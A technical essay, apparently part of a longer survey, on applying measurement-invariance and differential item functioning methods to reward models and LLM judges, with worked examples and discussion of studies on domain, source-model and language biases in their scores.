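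This choice assumes that the slopes of A and B are the same in both domains. One could instead set the scale by holding C's slope at 0.8 in both domains. The standard deviation of quality in code would then be 0.375 times that in chat, and the code slopes of A and B would rise to 2.67 and 1.33. These values reproduce the same covariances, so the only reason to prefer the original account is that it requires one reward model to have changed instead of two.

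Partial invariance raises a further problem when there are more than two domains. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, object that it can base each comparison on different indicators. For instance, chat and code might be compared through reward models A and B, and chat and mathematics through B and C. The two differences in quality would then reflect different combinations of reward models.

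### A shift that all the reward models share

The example is solvable because C departs from the other two. Now suppose that all three reward models treat code as one unit of quality worse than it is. A reward model with offset o and slope s then gives

o + s × (quality − 1) = (o − s) + s × quality.

A's mean code score falls from 2 to 1, B's from 2 to 1.5 and C's from 1.6 to 1.3, exactly as they would if the code really were one unit worse. The model with partial invariance fits as well as before, so the investigator concludes that the code fixes have a mean quality of 1, mistaking the fault for impact.

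The shift is undetectable only if it is proportional to the slopes. If each reward model instead deducted one point from every code score, code would appear one unit worse from A's scores and two units worse from B's, so the test of equal offsets would fail. But if the reward models had similar slopes, the apparent drops in quality would also be similar, and the deduction would again look like worse code.

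A fault shared by all the slopes can go unnoticed in the same way. If every slope in a domain halves, the investigator will conclude that quality there varies half as much. Preference data could easily produce such a fault. If judges agree less about stories than about mathematical solutions, any reward model fitted to their judgments will have a lower slope for stories. A panel of these models could then pass the test of equal slopes even though each model's score rises less for an improvement in a story than for an equal improvement in a solution.

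Survey researchers face the same limit. Robitzsch and Lüdtke note that invariance tests can detect only differences specific to particular items, and typically miss systematic response styles, such as a group's habit of choosing high answers to every question.

Shared faults are likely among reward models, because developers often start from the same base models and train on the same preference data. There is direct evidence of shared errors among LLM judges, language models that a prompt instructs to grade responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten such judges on 1,133 pairs from RewardBench. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is

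k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which comes to about 3.5 for these ten. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.206, or about 4.9. The shared errors also persisted across model families and prompt styles. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Errors shift a domain's scores only if they lean in one direction. Correlated errors may not, because they can be too high on some responses and too low on others. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found errors that leaned towards one label in a labelling task. Its nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On those items, 51% of the errors were wrong answers of "contradiction",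 although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of the whole set.

Human ratings could reveal a shift that the reward models share and people do not. But if the investigator treats the ratings as just a fourth indicator, the three reward models will agree with one another and disagree with the raters. A procedure that relies on most indicators being sound will then flag the human ratings as having DIF. To avoid this, the investigator has to choose the ratings as the anchor in advance and defend the assumption that raters apply the same standard to chat and code.

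### Evidence from LLM judges

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a multi-group factor analysis of reward models with task domains as groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) considered using the method to compare language models' answers on personality tests, but abandoned it because no factor model of human personality fitted those answers acceptably. The closest applied work studies LLM judges. Its results apply to reward models only by analogy because LLM judges, unlike trained reward models, grade by criteria written into a prompt, often on a short scale such as 1 to 5.

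Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges on summaries, dialogue, answers to user prompts, and generated images. Their indicators were four versions of each grading prompt: the original and one each with typos, extra line breaks, and synonyms. Each version had its own slope and thresholds (the levels of quality at which the judge moves up to the next score), but all four shared one estimate of each sample's quality.

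The researchers compared judges with people by measuring the gap in estimated quality between top-rated and bottom-rated samples, then dividing the judge's gap by the human gap. Depending on the judge and criterion, the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 2.29 for summaries and from 1.71 to 3.19 for dialogue. It reached 4.40 for the visual quality of edited images. The ratio depended more on the task than on the size of the judge. All seven judges had a larger gap than people on every dialogue criterion, a shared difference that would be hard to see without the human ratings. The study does not test offsets across tasks, because the model gives quality the same standard normal prior in each fit.

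Choi and colleagues also found a difference between text and images that matches the distinction between slope and construct. For the coherence of summaries, the judges' estimates of quality rose steadily with the human score, though at different rates. Choi and colleagues call this a calibration mismatch and suggest that rescaling might partly correct it. For the visual quality of edited images, the estimates levelled off or fell as the human score rose, and correlations between judges and people on the image tasks were close to zero. They call this a validity gap, since the judges may be assessing something different from what people assess. Yet reliability, the share of variance in the estimates not due to estimation error, was highest for images, at 0.80 to 0.96.

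Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that reliability is also a poor basis for comparing domains. Choi and colleagues consider a judge unfit for use if its reliability is under 0.7, but Zhu points out that reliability also depends on how much the samples vary. In Zhu's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-item checklists. For the 180 answers with usable verdicts, a standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied.

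A reward model could therefore look less reliable for code than for chat merely because the code responses were more alike. Raw slopes avoid this problem in the linear model because they do not change with the spread of quality. In Zhu's experiment, the judge's errors clustered by question and within answers, so the coefficient counted some of them as real differences between answers. Independent errors would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.470.

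Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared a panel of 17 LLM judges with eight human raters on 1,600 summaries. Each panel scored coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each panel, in which the log-odds of a rating one step higher equal

summary quality − rater severity − criterion severity − threshold.

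The human and LLM panels' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37. The LLM panel separated the summaries more reliably than the human panel (0.948 compared with 0.859), perhaps partly because it had more raters. An investigator with only the LLM ratings would have seen that they were precise, but could not have known how weakly they matched human judgment.

Cong and colleagues then measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion fell from the model's predictions, which they call residual hardness. It correlated at only 0.145 between the panels. They classed a case as hard if its residual hardness was above its panel's median. For consistency, 74.7% of cases were hard for the LLM judges and 50.8% for people, while for coherence the figures were 34.8% and 57.3%. The criteria play a role similar to domains here, and the result suggests that a model with one severity per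 rater and one per criterion fits the two panels' ratings unequally well, depending on the criterion. It does not show whether the LLM judges were too strict or too lenient.

Task categories appear more directly in *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of 820 problems. Five LLM judges scored the answers of 53 model configurations, and the researchers estimated one offset per judge. The most lenient and the strictest judge differed by 1.10 logits (units of log-odds), about a third of the range of ability on the leaderboard. Agreement between judges, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.816 and ranged from 0.682 for constraint-satisfaction problems to 0.868 for quantitative reasoning.

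Agreement could be lower on constraints because the judgments are noisier there, or because some judges become more lenient relative to the rest. The published model gives each judge the same offset in every category, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. Separate offsets for each category would show which judges had changed relative to the others, but not leniency common to all five, because the model also estimates each problem's difficulty and would treat that leniency as easier problems.

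### Whether valid comparison requires invariance

Some survey researchers think invariance tests receive too much weight. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance*, argue that many tests fail because the scales have fixed ends. When a group's average is near the top of a scale, its answers have little room to vary, so their covariances shrink and the slopes look different even if everyone understands the questions the same way. They prefer to check whether a measure relates to outside variables as theory predicts.

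Rubrics and LLM judges give scores with fixed limits, so the scores vary less when most responses are near the top. A yes-or-no criterion that half the responses meet has a variance of 0.25, but one that 95% meet has a variance of 0.0475. A rubric could therefore appear to have a flatter slope in chat only because most chat replies already pass. The objection is weaker for ordinary reward models, whose scores have no fixed limits.

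Meuleman and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that validating scores against outside measures already assumes the scores are comparable. For example, one might validate a reward model's code scores against unit tests and its chat scores against user ratings. Strong correlations in both domains would show that the scores are useful within each, but not that a passing program and a four-star reply deserve the same reward.

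The two groups also disagree about whether indicators reflect a construct or define it. Welzel and colleagues treat the values they study as defined by their components, which need not be correlated, while Meuleman and colleagues find the theoretical case for this insufficient. Each view suits some cases in reward modeling. A rubric might define good code as working, secure and readable, even though secure code can be hard to read. Low correlations among these criteria would not be a defect, and a one-factor model would be the wrong test. But when developers train several reward models to predict the same preferences, it is reasonable to expect their scores to reflect something in common.

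Robitzsch and Lüdtke go further and argue that valid comparisons of group means and standard deviations do not require invariance. Researchers can average over indicators that behave differently across groups, much as they average a treatment effect that differs between patients. Removing such an indicator may remove part of the construct. Robitzsch and Lüdtke would accept a model deliberately restricted to equal slopes and offsets, weight every indicator equally, and count the disagreement among indicators as additional uncertainty.

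A developer could follow this advice by defining quality as the average of A, B and C. In the worked example, the combined score would then compare the domain means correctly, averaging 1.87 in both domains when average quality is 2 in both. However, RLHF rewards individual responses, and the combined score still rises less for an improvement in code than for an equal improvement in chat. The defence is therefore stronger for a developer who reports average quality by domain than for one who trains a policy on the scores.

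Researchers still disagree about invariance testing. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) calls it "rarely appropriate" for comparative psychology. Raykov (2024), in *Measurement Invariance is Not Sufficient for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons*, raises the opposite concern, that a measure can satisfy invariance without capturing comparable constructs in every group. This would happen with a panel of reward models that scored only length.

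## Differential item functioning at equal quality

Human ratings can provide evidence about quality that a panel of reward models cannot. An investigator can sort chat replies and code fixes by rating, then check whether a reward model accepts equally good responses equally often in both domains. Accepting a response means scoring it above a threshold, such as the one a developer uses to select responses for further training.

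This is a test of differential item functioning (DIF) with a single item, the reward model's decision to accept or reject. The human rating takes the place of ability. Educational testers have two standard methods for detecting DIF. The Mantel–Haenszel test compares the groups at each ability level and pools the results, while logistic regression fits a curve to each group.

### The Mantel–Haenszel test

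Suppose an investigator collects 100 chat responses and 100 code responses that humans rated 2, and the same number that humans rated 4, then applies the same score threshold to all 400.

| Human rating | Chat: pass, fail | Code: pass, fail | Odds of passing, chat ÷ code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30, 70 | 50, 50 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 60, 40 | 78, 22 | 0.42 |

At rating 2, the odds of passing are 30/70 = 0.43 for chat and 50/50 = 1 for code. At rating 4, they are 1.5 for chat and 3.55 for code. The odds for chat are less than half those for code at both ratings.

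Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, showed how testers could use the procedure to study item bias. It combines the odds ratios from all levels into one. In the notation of Michaelides (2008), in *An Illustration of a Mantel-Haenszel Procedure to Flag Misbehaving Common Items*, the common odds ratio is

Σ (A × D / N) / Σ (B × C / N),

where A and B are the passes and fails for chat at one rating, C and D are those for code, and N is the total number of responses at that rating. For the example:

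rating 2: A × D / N = 30 × 50 / 200 = 7.5 and B × C / N = 70 × 50 / 200 = 17.5

rating 4: A × D / N = 60 × 22 / 200 = 6.6 and B × C / N = 40 × 78 / 200 = 15.6

common odds ratio = (7.5 + 6.6) / (17.5 + 15.6) = 14.1 / 33.1 = 0.43.

A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF on average. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts the ratio to a scale called delta by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives about +2.0 here. The positive sign means the reward model favours code. ETS calls DIF negligible if the absolute value of delta is below 1 or delta is not significantly different from zero, large if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and intermediate otherwise.

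The example only just counts as large, because its delta has a standard error of about 0.5. With half as many responses and the same percentages, the DIF would count as intermediate. The standard error also assumes independent responses, so it understates the uncertainty if many of them answer the same few prompts.

The size limits matter most in large samples, where even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, while the significance requirement matters more in small samples. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (Meyer, Griston and colleagues, 2026) applied the same limits to a 20-question survey of students. Three questions showed moderate DIF by race, but none of the differences was significant, and two of the three favoured the underrepresented group.

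Comparing responses at the same rating can reverse the result of comparing overall pass rates, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Suppose 90% of a developer's chat responses have a rating of 4 and 90% of the code responses have a rating of 2. With the pass rates in the table, 57% of chat responses and 53% of code responses pass. The reward model appears to favour chat overall, although it favours code at both ratings.

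### Separating uniform from non-uniform DIF

Pooling can also hide DIF. Suppose chat responses pass 30 and 60 times in 100, as before, but code responses now pass 40 times at rating 2 and 50 times at rating 4. Code has the advantage among weak responses and chat among good ones. The common odds ratio is (9 + 15) / (14 + 10) = 1, so the Mantel–Haenszel test finds nothing. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) notes that the method is not designed to detect DIF that varies with ability, and compares it with a more general one based on logistic regression:

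log-odds of passing = a + b × quality + c × domain + d × domain × quality,

where domain is 0 for chat and 1 for code. The investigator first fits the model with quality alone, then adds the domain term and finally the domain-by-quality term, checking at each step whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. If only the domain term matters, the DIF is uniform. If the domain-by-quality term matters, the DIF is non-uniform.

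| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Chat passes at ratings 2 and 4 | 30, 60 | 30, 60 |
| Code passes at ratings 2 and 4 | 50, 78 | 40, 50 |
| Common odds ratio | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Code's lead in log-odds at ratings 2 and 4 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.44, −0.41 |
| Domain term (c) | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Domain-by-quality term (d) | 0.01 | −0.42 |

The table subtracts 3 from each quality rating, so c is the difference between the domains at a rating of 3. Without this shift, c in the second example would be 1.29, a large difference at a rating of 0, which no response received. The domain-by-quality term is the same either way. In the second example, code's lead falls by 0.42 for each additional rating point, an estimate about two standard errors from zero.

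With a pass mark, a difference in noise can look like a difference in slope, because the chance of passing rises with quality at a rate that depends on the slope divided by the spread of the errors. If code scores are noisier than chat scores but have the same slope, their curve will be flatter and d will be negative. Regressing the raw score on the same four terms avoids this problem, since c then estimates the difference in offset and d the difference in slope. The pass-or-fail version is still useful for a developer who filters responses, because noise changes which ones pass.

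*A Handbook on the Theory and Methods of Differential Item Functioning (DIF)* (Zumbo, 1999) extends logistic regression to ordered scores, such as an LLM judge's grades from 1 to 5. Michaelides describes a simpler measure for graded answers, the standardised mean difference. It averages the gaps between the two groups' mean scores at each level of ability, weighted by how many members of one group are at each level. Suppose code responses score 1 point higher than the other group's at rating 2 and 0.5 points lower at rating 4, and three-quarters of the code responses are at rating 2 and the rest at rating 4. The result is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 points in favour of code. This result would change if the policy wrote better code, even if the reward model stayed the same.

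### What to match on

An investigator who lacks human ratings and matches responses on the reward score instead will never find DIF, even if every code score is three points too high. This is because a response that scores 4 passes a threshold of 3 whether it is chat or code.

School tests avoid this problem by matching pupils on their total score over many questions, of which the question under study is only one. The equivalent for reward models is to match responses on their average score across a panel of reward models. But if some of those models score code too high, the average will also be too high for code, and the code responses will be worse than the chat responses they are matched with.

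Suppose five reward models score quality without error and on the same scale, except that two of them add one point to all code responses. The average score for code is then 0.4 points too high. When code is compared with other responses that have the same average score, the two faulty models appear to score code 0.6 points too high rather than 1, and the three sound models appear to score it 0.4 points too low.

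Testers try to remove this contamination by purification. They flag the items with the most DIF, drop them from the total, match the groups again on what remains and repeat until the flags stop changing. If the investigator flags reward models with an apparent difference above half a point, the first round removes the two faulty models from the average. The average of the other three is accurate, so the second round shows the full one-point fault in the two models and no fault in the rest.

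If three of the five are faulty, the same procedure fails.

| | Two faulty models | Three faulty models |
|---|---|---|
| Points that the panel average adds to code | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Apparent DIF in the faulty models | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Apparent DIF in the sound models | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Models that the first round removes | The two faulty ones | The two sound ones |
| Apparent DIF in the removed models after purification | +1.0 | −1.0 |

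Purification thus relies on the same assumption as many anchors, that most items are sound. Even in educational testing, refining the matching total this way does not always make DIF results more accurate, despite a common belief that it does. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013) found this using simulations in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*.

Michaelides gives a further reason not to delete flagged items automatically. A question may become easier from one year to the next because what schools teach has really improved, and the test should measure that improvement. Similarly, if only one reward model in a panel can recognise a subtle bug, its code scores will differ from the others', and purification would discard the best evidence about the code.

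Ratings from outside the panel avoid the circularity, as long as the raters apply the same standard in both domains, and they can be more detailed than one overall grade. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of a habit in the Mandarin prose of language models, scored variants of the same answers with five reward models. For one comparison, it kept only variants with equal ratings on every applicable dimension of a 24-part quality rubric, except the rating of how clearly the text used the construction under study. Matching on that rating would have removed part of the difference it was studying. Exact matching on so many ratings is practical for close variants of one answer, but a chat reply and a code fix will rarely have equal ratings on every dimension, and some dimensions will apply to only one of them.

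A related method, differential rater functioning, examines the scorer directly and is traditionally used to check whether exam judges are harsher on some groups of pupils. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it to language models that rate hateful comments, with a term for how much more severe a model is on a particular question than its general severity predicts. A similar term for domains instead of questions would show whether a judge was unusually strict about code. Most of the models in the study also became stricter when the questions came in reverse order, so an investigator should present the grading criteria in the same order for every domain.

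### Expert abstracts from eight fields

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models treat groups of people equally when each group asks different questions. It defines the groups by occupation, using eight academic fields from physics to quantitative finance, and draws 2,000 papers per field from arXiv, a public archive of research papers. Each prompt asks for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the response is that paper's actual abstract. The study assumes that abstracts from different fields are equally good instead of matching them on quality.

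The average score differed between fields for all eight reward models in the study. For each model, between 23 and 26 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different averages. The overall F values were very large, from 70 to 518, but F grows with sample size and there were 16,000 abstracts. These values imply that field accounts for about 3% of the variance in ArmoRM's scores, the smallest share among the eight models, and about 18% in Mistral-RM's, the largest.

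Whether this is DIF or impact depends on how good the abstracts are. Song and colleagues define a fair reward model as one that gives equal average scores to groups whose prompts have equal true quality, and argue that expert authorship ensures high quality in every field. That argument supports a minimum standard, but expert abstracts can all be correct and coherent while those in one field are clearer or more complete than those in another. The prompts may also differ in difficulty, because a title that states the main theorem reveals more of the abstract than one that names a broad topic. A matched study would need specialists to rate the abstracts so that scores could be compared between fields at each rating.

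One of Song and colleagues' results is informative even without the assumption of equal quality. They correlated the field averages from one model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, with those from the other seven. If every model measured the same quality by a rule that was the same in all fields, these averages would rise and fall together, however the fields differed in true quality. Five correlations were between 0.82 and 0.99, but the one with ArmoRM was −0.26 and the one with Eurus-RM was −0.74, so Nemotron and Eurus cannot both be measuring the same quality by rules that hold across fields. The high correlations are harder to interpret, since they could reflect real differences in quality or a fault that the models share.

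Song and colleagues also suggest that better reward models are fairer, but their measure does not support this. They divide the largest gap between two fields by the model's mean score, but preference training leaves the zero point of that score arbitrary. If two fields average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the mean. Adding ten to every score lowers this to 9% without changing any difference between responses. Nemotron, which ranked first on RewardBench, had a gap of only 12% by this measure, but field accounts for about 16% of the variation in its scores, the second-largest share among the eight models.

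### Responses from different language models

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, do use an outside measure, but their groups are the language models that wrote the responses. They match on Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The gap between two models' ratings implies an expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((rival's Elo − model's Elo) / 400)).

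The reward model's scores also imply a win rate, the average of σ(model's score − rival's score) over a set of prompts. The Mismatch Degree is the absolute difference between this rate and the expected win rate, divided by the larger of the expected win and loss rates. For example, if users prefer a model 40% of the time and the reward model's scores imply 78%, the Mismatch Degree is 0.38 / 0.60, or about 0.63.

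Zhu and colleagues scored responses to 805 prompts with five reward models. Average scores generally rose with the language models' Elo ratings, but some language models scored far higher than their ratings would predict. The most extreme case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preferences. Its mismatch against GPT-4o-mini ranged from 0.162 for one reward model to 0.639 for Skywork-Reward.

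The researchers then found the constant that made the two win rates equal when added to the overvalued model's scores. They used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and retrained each reward model on the relabeled pairs. Skywork-Reward's accuracy on the chat portion of RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, rose from 68.7% to 73.9%, compared with 68.9% after training on the uncorrected pairs.

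Style is a likely cause of the mismatch. Before the correction, emojis were 2.38 times as common in the responses that Skywork-Reward preferred as in those it rejected. After the correction, the ratio in the relabelled data was 0.61, so the correction may have overshot for emojis.

The mismatch between Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and GPT-4o-mini also varied by task:

| Task | Mismatch Degree for Skywork-Reward |
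|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | 0.322 |
| Instruction following | 0.411 |
| Creative writing | 0.538 |
| Code generation | 0.736 |
| Factual questions | 0.894 |

A single constant raised average accuracy on RM-Bench from the original model's 69.9% to 71.4%, and a separate constant for each task category raised it to 72.3%. Skywork-Reward's preference for one source of responses therefore seems to depend on the task, so a developer who compares two policies by their scores could misjudge the gap more in one domain than in another.

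These figures cannot be used to tell whether the reward model scores code too low relative to chat. Both language models answer the same prompts, so any constant added to all scores for a prompt or domain cancels. The mismatch also depends on the slope, or how far apart the reward model's scores are for a given difference in quality. If one language model leads by 0.2 points on every mathematics prompt, its implied win rate is 55%, while a lead of 2 points gives 88%. A low mismatch in mathematics could therefore come from small score gaps. If the expected win rates are based on overall Elo ratings, real differences between tasks in the language models' relative strength will also count as mismatch. Using Elo ratings from votes on each category would address this last problem.

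### How the matching variable changes the flags

An audit of a safety benchmark shows how much DIF results can depend on the choice of matching variable. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) studied HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts from the HELM Safety benchmark. The test-takers were 81 language models and the items were 398 prompts. A model passed an item only if two LLM judges both gave its response the top safety score.

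The researchers compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. They estimated each model's overall tendency to refuse harmful requests, divided the models into three bands by that estimate, and ran a Mantel–Haenszel test on each prompt. They checked the results with a logistic regression that used the continuous estimate. Because 398 tests would produce many false alarms, they simulated 5,000 datasets without differential item functioning and recorded the largest test statistic in each. They flagged only prompts whose statistic exceeded the 95th percentile of these values.

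The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 13 prompts and the logistic regression flagged 17. HarmBench contains three kinds of prompt: direct requests, requests embedded in longer scenarios, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues estimated ability separately for each kind and matched on those estimates, only 1 flag remained under Mantel–Haenszel and 2 under logistic regression.

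A total score that combines different abilities can produce such flags. A model that passes 90% of the other prompts and 50% of the copyright prompts has about the same total as one that passes 77% of the other prompts and 90% of the copyright prompts. If the first profile were typical of one developer's models and the second of the other's, models with equal totals would differ on many prompts. The responses suggest that HarmBench measures more than one ability. A statistical model with three abilities predicted held-out results better than any with one, and the estimated ability for copyright prompts correlated at only 0.45 with that for direct requests.

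Stewart and colleagues caution that the narrower matching could also hide real differences, because each ability estimate comes from the same prompts being tested. If one developer's models did worse on every copyright prompt, their estimated copyright ability would fall and no single prompt would stand out. The researchers did not try anchor purification because they could not establish that it would work with groups of 21 and 11 models, many of them closely related.

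The audit also includes a clear case of a large score difference with little sign of DIF. Closed models passed 77.6% of the prompts on average and open-weight models passed 50.7%, but no prompt met the strict cutoff for DIF under any form of matching.

The flags concern language models and their developers, so they aren't evidence about reward scores. But flags for reward models would also depend on the matching variable. Suppose raters weigh accuracy and tone equally, while a reward model's score is 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × tone in every domain. Suppose also that chat replies with an overall rating of 3 typically have accuracy 2 and tone 4, while code fixes with the same rating have accuracy 4 and tone 2. The chat replies then score 2.4 and the code fixes 3.6.

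Matching responses on the overall rating gives DIF of 1.2 points in favour of code, but matching on accuracy and tone separately gives none, because the reward model applies the same rule to code and chat. If the score is meant to express overall quality as people judge it, the first result is the relevant one, and the second explains it. A developer who applies one threshold to both domains will still keep more code than chat of the same overall quality.

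## The same content in different languages and dialects

Translation makes it possible to match responses without relying on ratings. A faithful Ukrainian translation of an English answer has the same content and quality as the original, so any difference in the scores a reward model gives them is a fault in the measure. The languages are the groups, and the difference in scores is differential item functioning (DIF).

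Parallel text can show whether a reward model that ranks responses well still has large offsets between its scores for different versions of the same content. If the texts span several tasks, they can also show whether a change of wording moves scores the same way in each task. Parallel text cannot compare tasks directly, because a response to one task, such as a condolence letter, cannot be translated into a response to another, such as a bug fix.

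### Twenty-three languages under one threshold

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) ran this test in 23 languages in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*. They took their texts from RewardBench and M-RewardBench, a version of it in 22 other languages. Both contain pairs of a better and a worse response in four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard (deliberately tricky pairs), Safety, and Reasoning (mathematics and code). Four reward models and four LLM judges scored the worse response from each pair on its own. The reward models scored 100 responses per category in each language.

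Languages with less text on the web tended to receive higher scores. The judges' averages, on a scale of 1 to 5, ranged from 3.20 for Italian to 3.71 for Hindi. The reward models' averages, on a standardised scale, ranged from −0.54 for English to 0.54 for Greek. Their rank correlation with each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, was −0.81. One exception was Indonesian, which the study classes as mid-resource but which scored as low as Chinese.

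The evaluators largely agreed about which languages scored highest and lowest, and two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. In a factor model, a score shift shared by several reward models would wrongly count as better answers. But the agreement was far from complete. The language averages of two reward models built on the same base model correlated at 0.59, and for some other pairs of evaluators the correlation was close to zero.

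Zhou and colleagues then used the median score for each reward model and category as a single acceptance threshold, and counted how many responses passed in each language. If language made no difference, about half would pass in each. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest acceptance rates, averaged over the four reward models.

| Category | Gap under one threshold | Gap after subtracting each language's average shift |
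|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 points | 13.5 points |
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 points | 13.0 points |
| Reasoning | 20.1 points | 7.5 points |
| Safety | 36.9 points | 12.2 points |

Subtracting each language's offset makes the average scores equal by construction, so the informative result is the gap that remains. Some of this gap arises because scores vary more in some languages than in others. Individual responses whose scores shifted differently across languages also accounted for 18.8% of the variance in the corrected scores, which a single offset per language cannot remove. Subtracting an offset is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each language. Both require language detection, which can fail on mixed-language text.

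One Safety prompt asks, "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The better response challenges the premise, which the worse one agrees with. Skywork-LLaMA-8B, one of the four reward models, ranks them correctly in both English and Ukrainian. But it gives the worse response −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passes the threshold. If these were scores for two responses to one prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula would favour the Ukrainian version by more than 3,000 to 1. Across the Safety category, the model accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

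### Why pairwise accuracy misses the shift

Skywork-LLaMA-8B's pairwise accuracy on those Safety pairs was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have little reason to suspect a problem. Because both responses in a pair are in the same language, any constant b that the reward model adds to all Ukrainian scores cancels, as it does in the training loss. The ranking is the same whether b is 0 or 8 points.

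Zhou and colleagues describe pairwise accuracy as above 90%, but many of their detailed figures are lower. Averaged over all languages in Chat and Safety, accuracy ranged from 83.0% to 90.9% for the reward models and from 80.0% to 87.5% for the judges. The lower figures don't undermine the argument, because acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points even among languages with accuracy above 95%.

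The data do not show whether the problem is in the offset or the slope. In this hypothetical example, a developer accepts any response that scores above 1.

| | English: −2 + 2 × quality | Ukrainian with a higher offset: 0 + 2 × quality | Ukrainian with a flatter slope: 1 + 1 × quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response (quality 3) | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Worse response (quality 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
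| Accepted responses | Better only | Both | Both |

The worse response scores 2 in Ukrainian under either rule. Zhou and colleagues analysed only the worse responses, because their scores vary more than those of the better ones. We therefore can't tell from their averages which rule applies. Some of the shift may well come from flatter slopes. After they removed each language's average, the standard deviation of scores was 5.92 in English but about 4.70 in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. One reward model, URM-LLaMA-8B, ranked 97% of chat pairs correctly in English but only 56% in Hebrew, which suggests it could barely distinguish good Hebrew answers from bad ones.

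The distinction matters when correcting the scores. Subtracting two points from every Ukrainian score would fix the higher offset. If the slope is flatter, the same subtraction would give the worse response its English score of 0, but the better one would score 2 instead of 4.

Pairs of responses in different languages can reveal an offset. If a reward model favours Ukrainian by b, the better response's lead shrinks by b when it is in English and the worse one is in Ukrainian, and grows by b when the languages are swapped. The model will therefore be more accurate when the better response is in Ukrainian.

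In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven LLM judges on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. Each judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language. Most judges favoured the English answer, and the language of the answers generally affected their choices more than the language of the question did.

The other study found the opposite bias, and the difference between comparing answers and scoring them one at a time does not fully explain this. Zhou, Luo and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which LLM judges scored single answers and gave lower scores to lower-resource languages. Flatter slopes could explain both results. If a judge's scores are compressed in a language it handles poorly, bad answers score too high and good ones too low, so the direction of the bias depends on which answers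 the researchers chose. No one appears to have tested this explanation. The evidence that language changes scores is stronger than the evidence about which languages benefit.

### What uncertainty leaves unexplained

Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain. This could raise scores in lower-resource languages, even though language models usually perform worse in them. To measure uncertainty, they used each reward model's base language model to calculate the negative log-likelihood of each response, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability.

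With the reward models combined, a language's average on this measure had a rank correlation of 0.81 with its average score. For individual reward models, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.67, and the lowest was not statistically significant.

The measure is hard to interpret because it sums the values of all the tokens in a response. For one base model, the total for Hebrew was 2.6 times the total for English, but the average per token was almost the same (33.97 and 33.52). Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of tokens, because tokenizers split less familiar languages into more pieces. Zhou, Resck and colleagues argue that averaging would therefore hide real difficulty. But a reward model that simply favoured longer token sequences would produce the same correlation.

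Other measures of uncertainty avoid this problem. URM-LLaMA-8B scores five attributes, and the disagreement among these scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the language averages. For two LLM judges, the disagreement among five repeated judgments of the same response had correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 with the averages. These results support a link between uncertainty and the language averages, though not necessarily a causal one.

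Uncertainty may explain part of the effect of language on scores, but not all of it. With the log-likelihood measure held constant, language still predicted scores in 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and category. It accounted for the most variance, 19%, for Skywork-LLaMA-8B on Chat-Hard.

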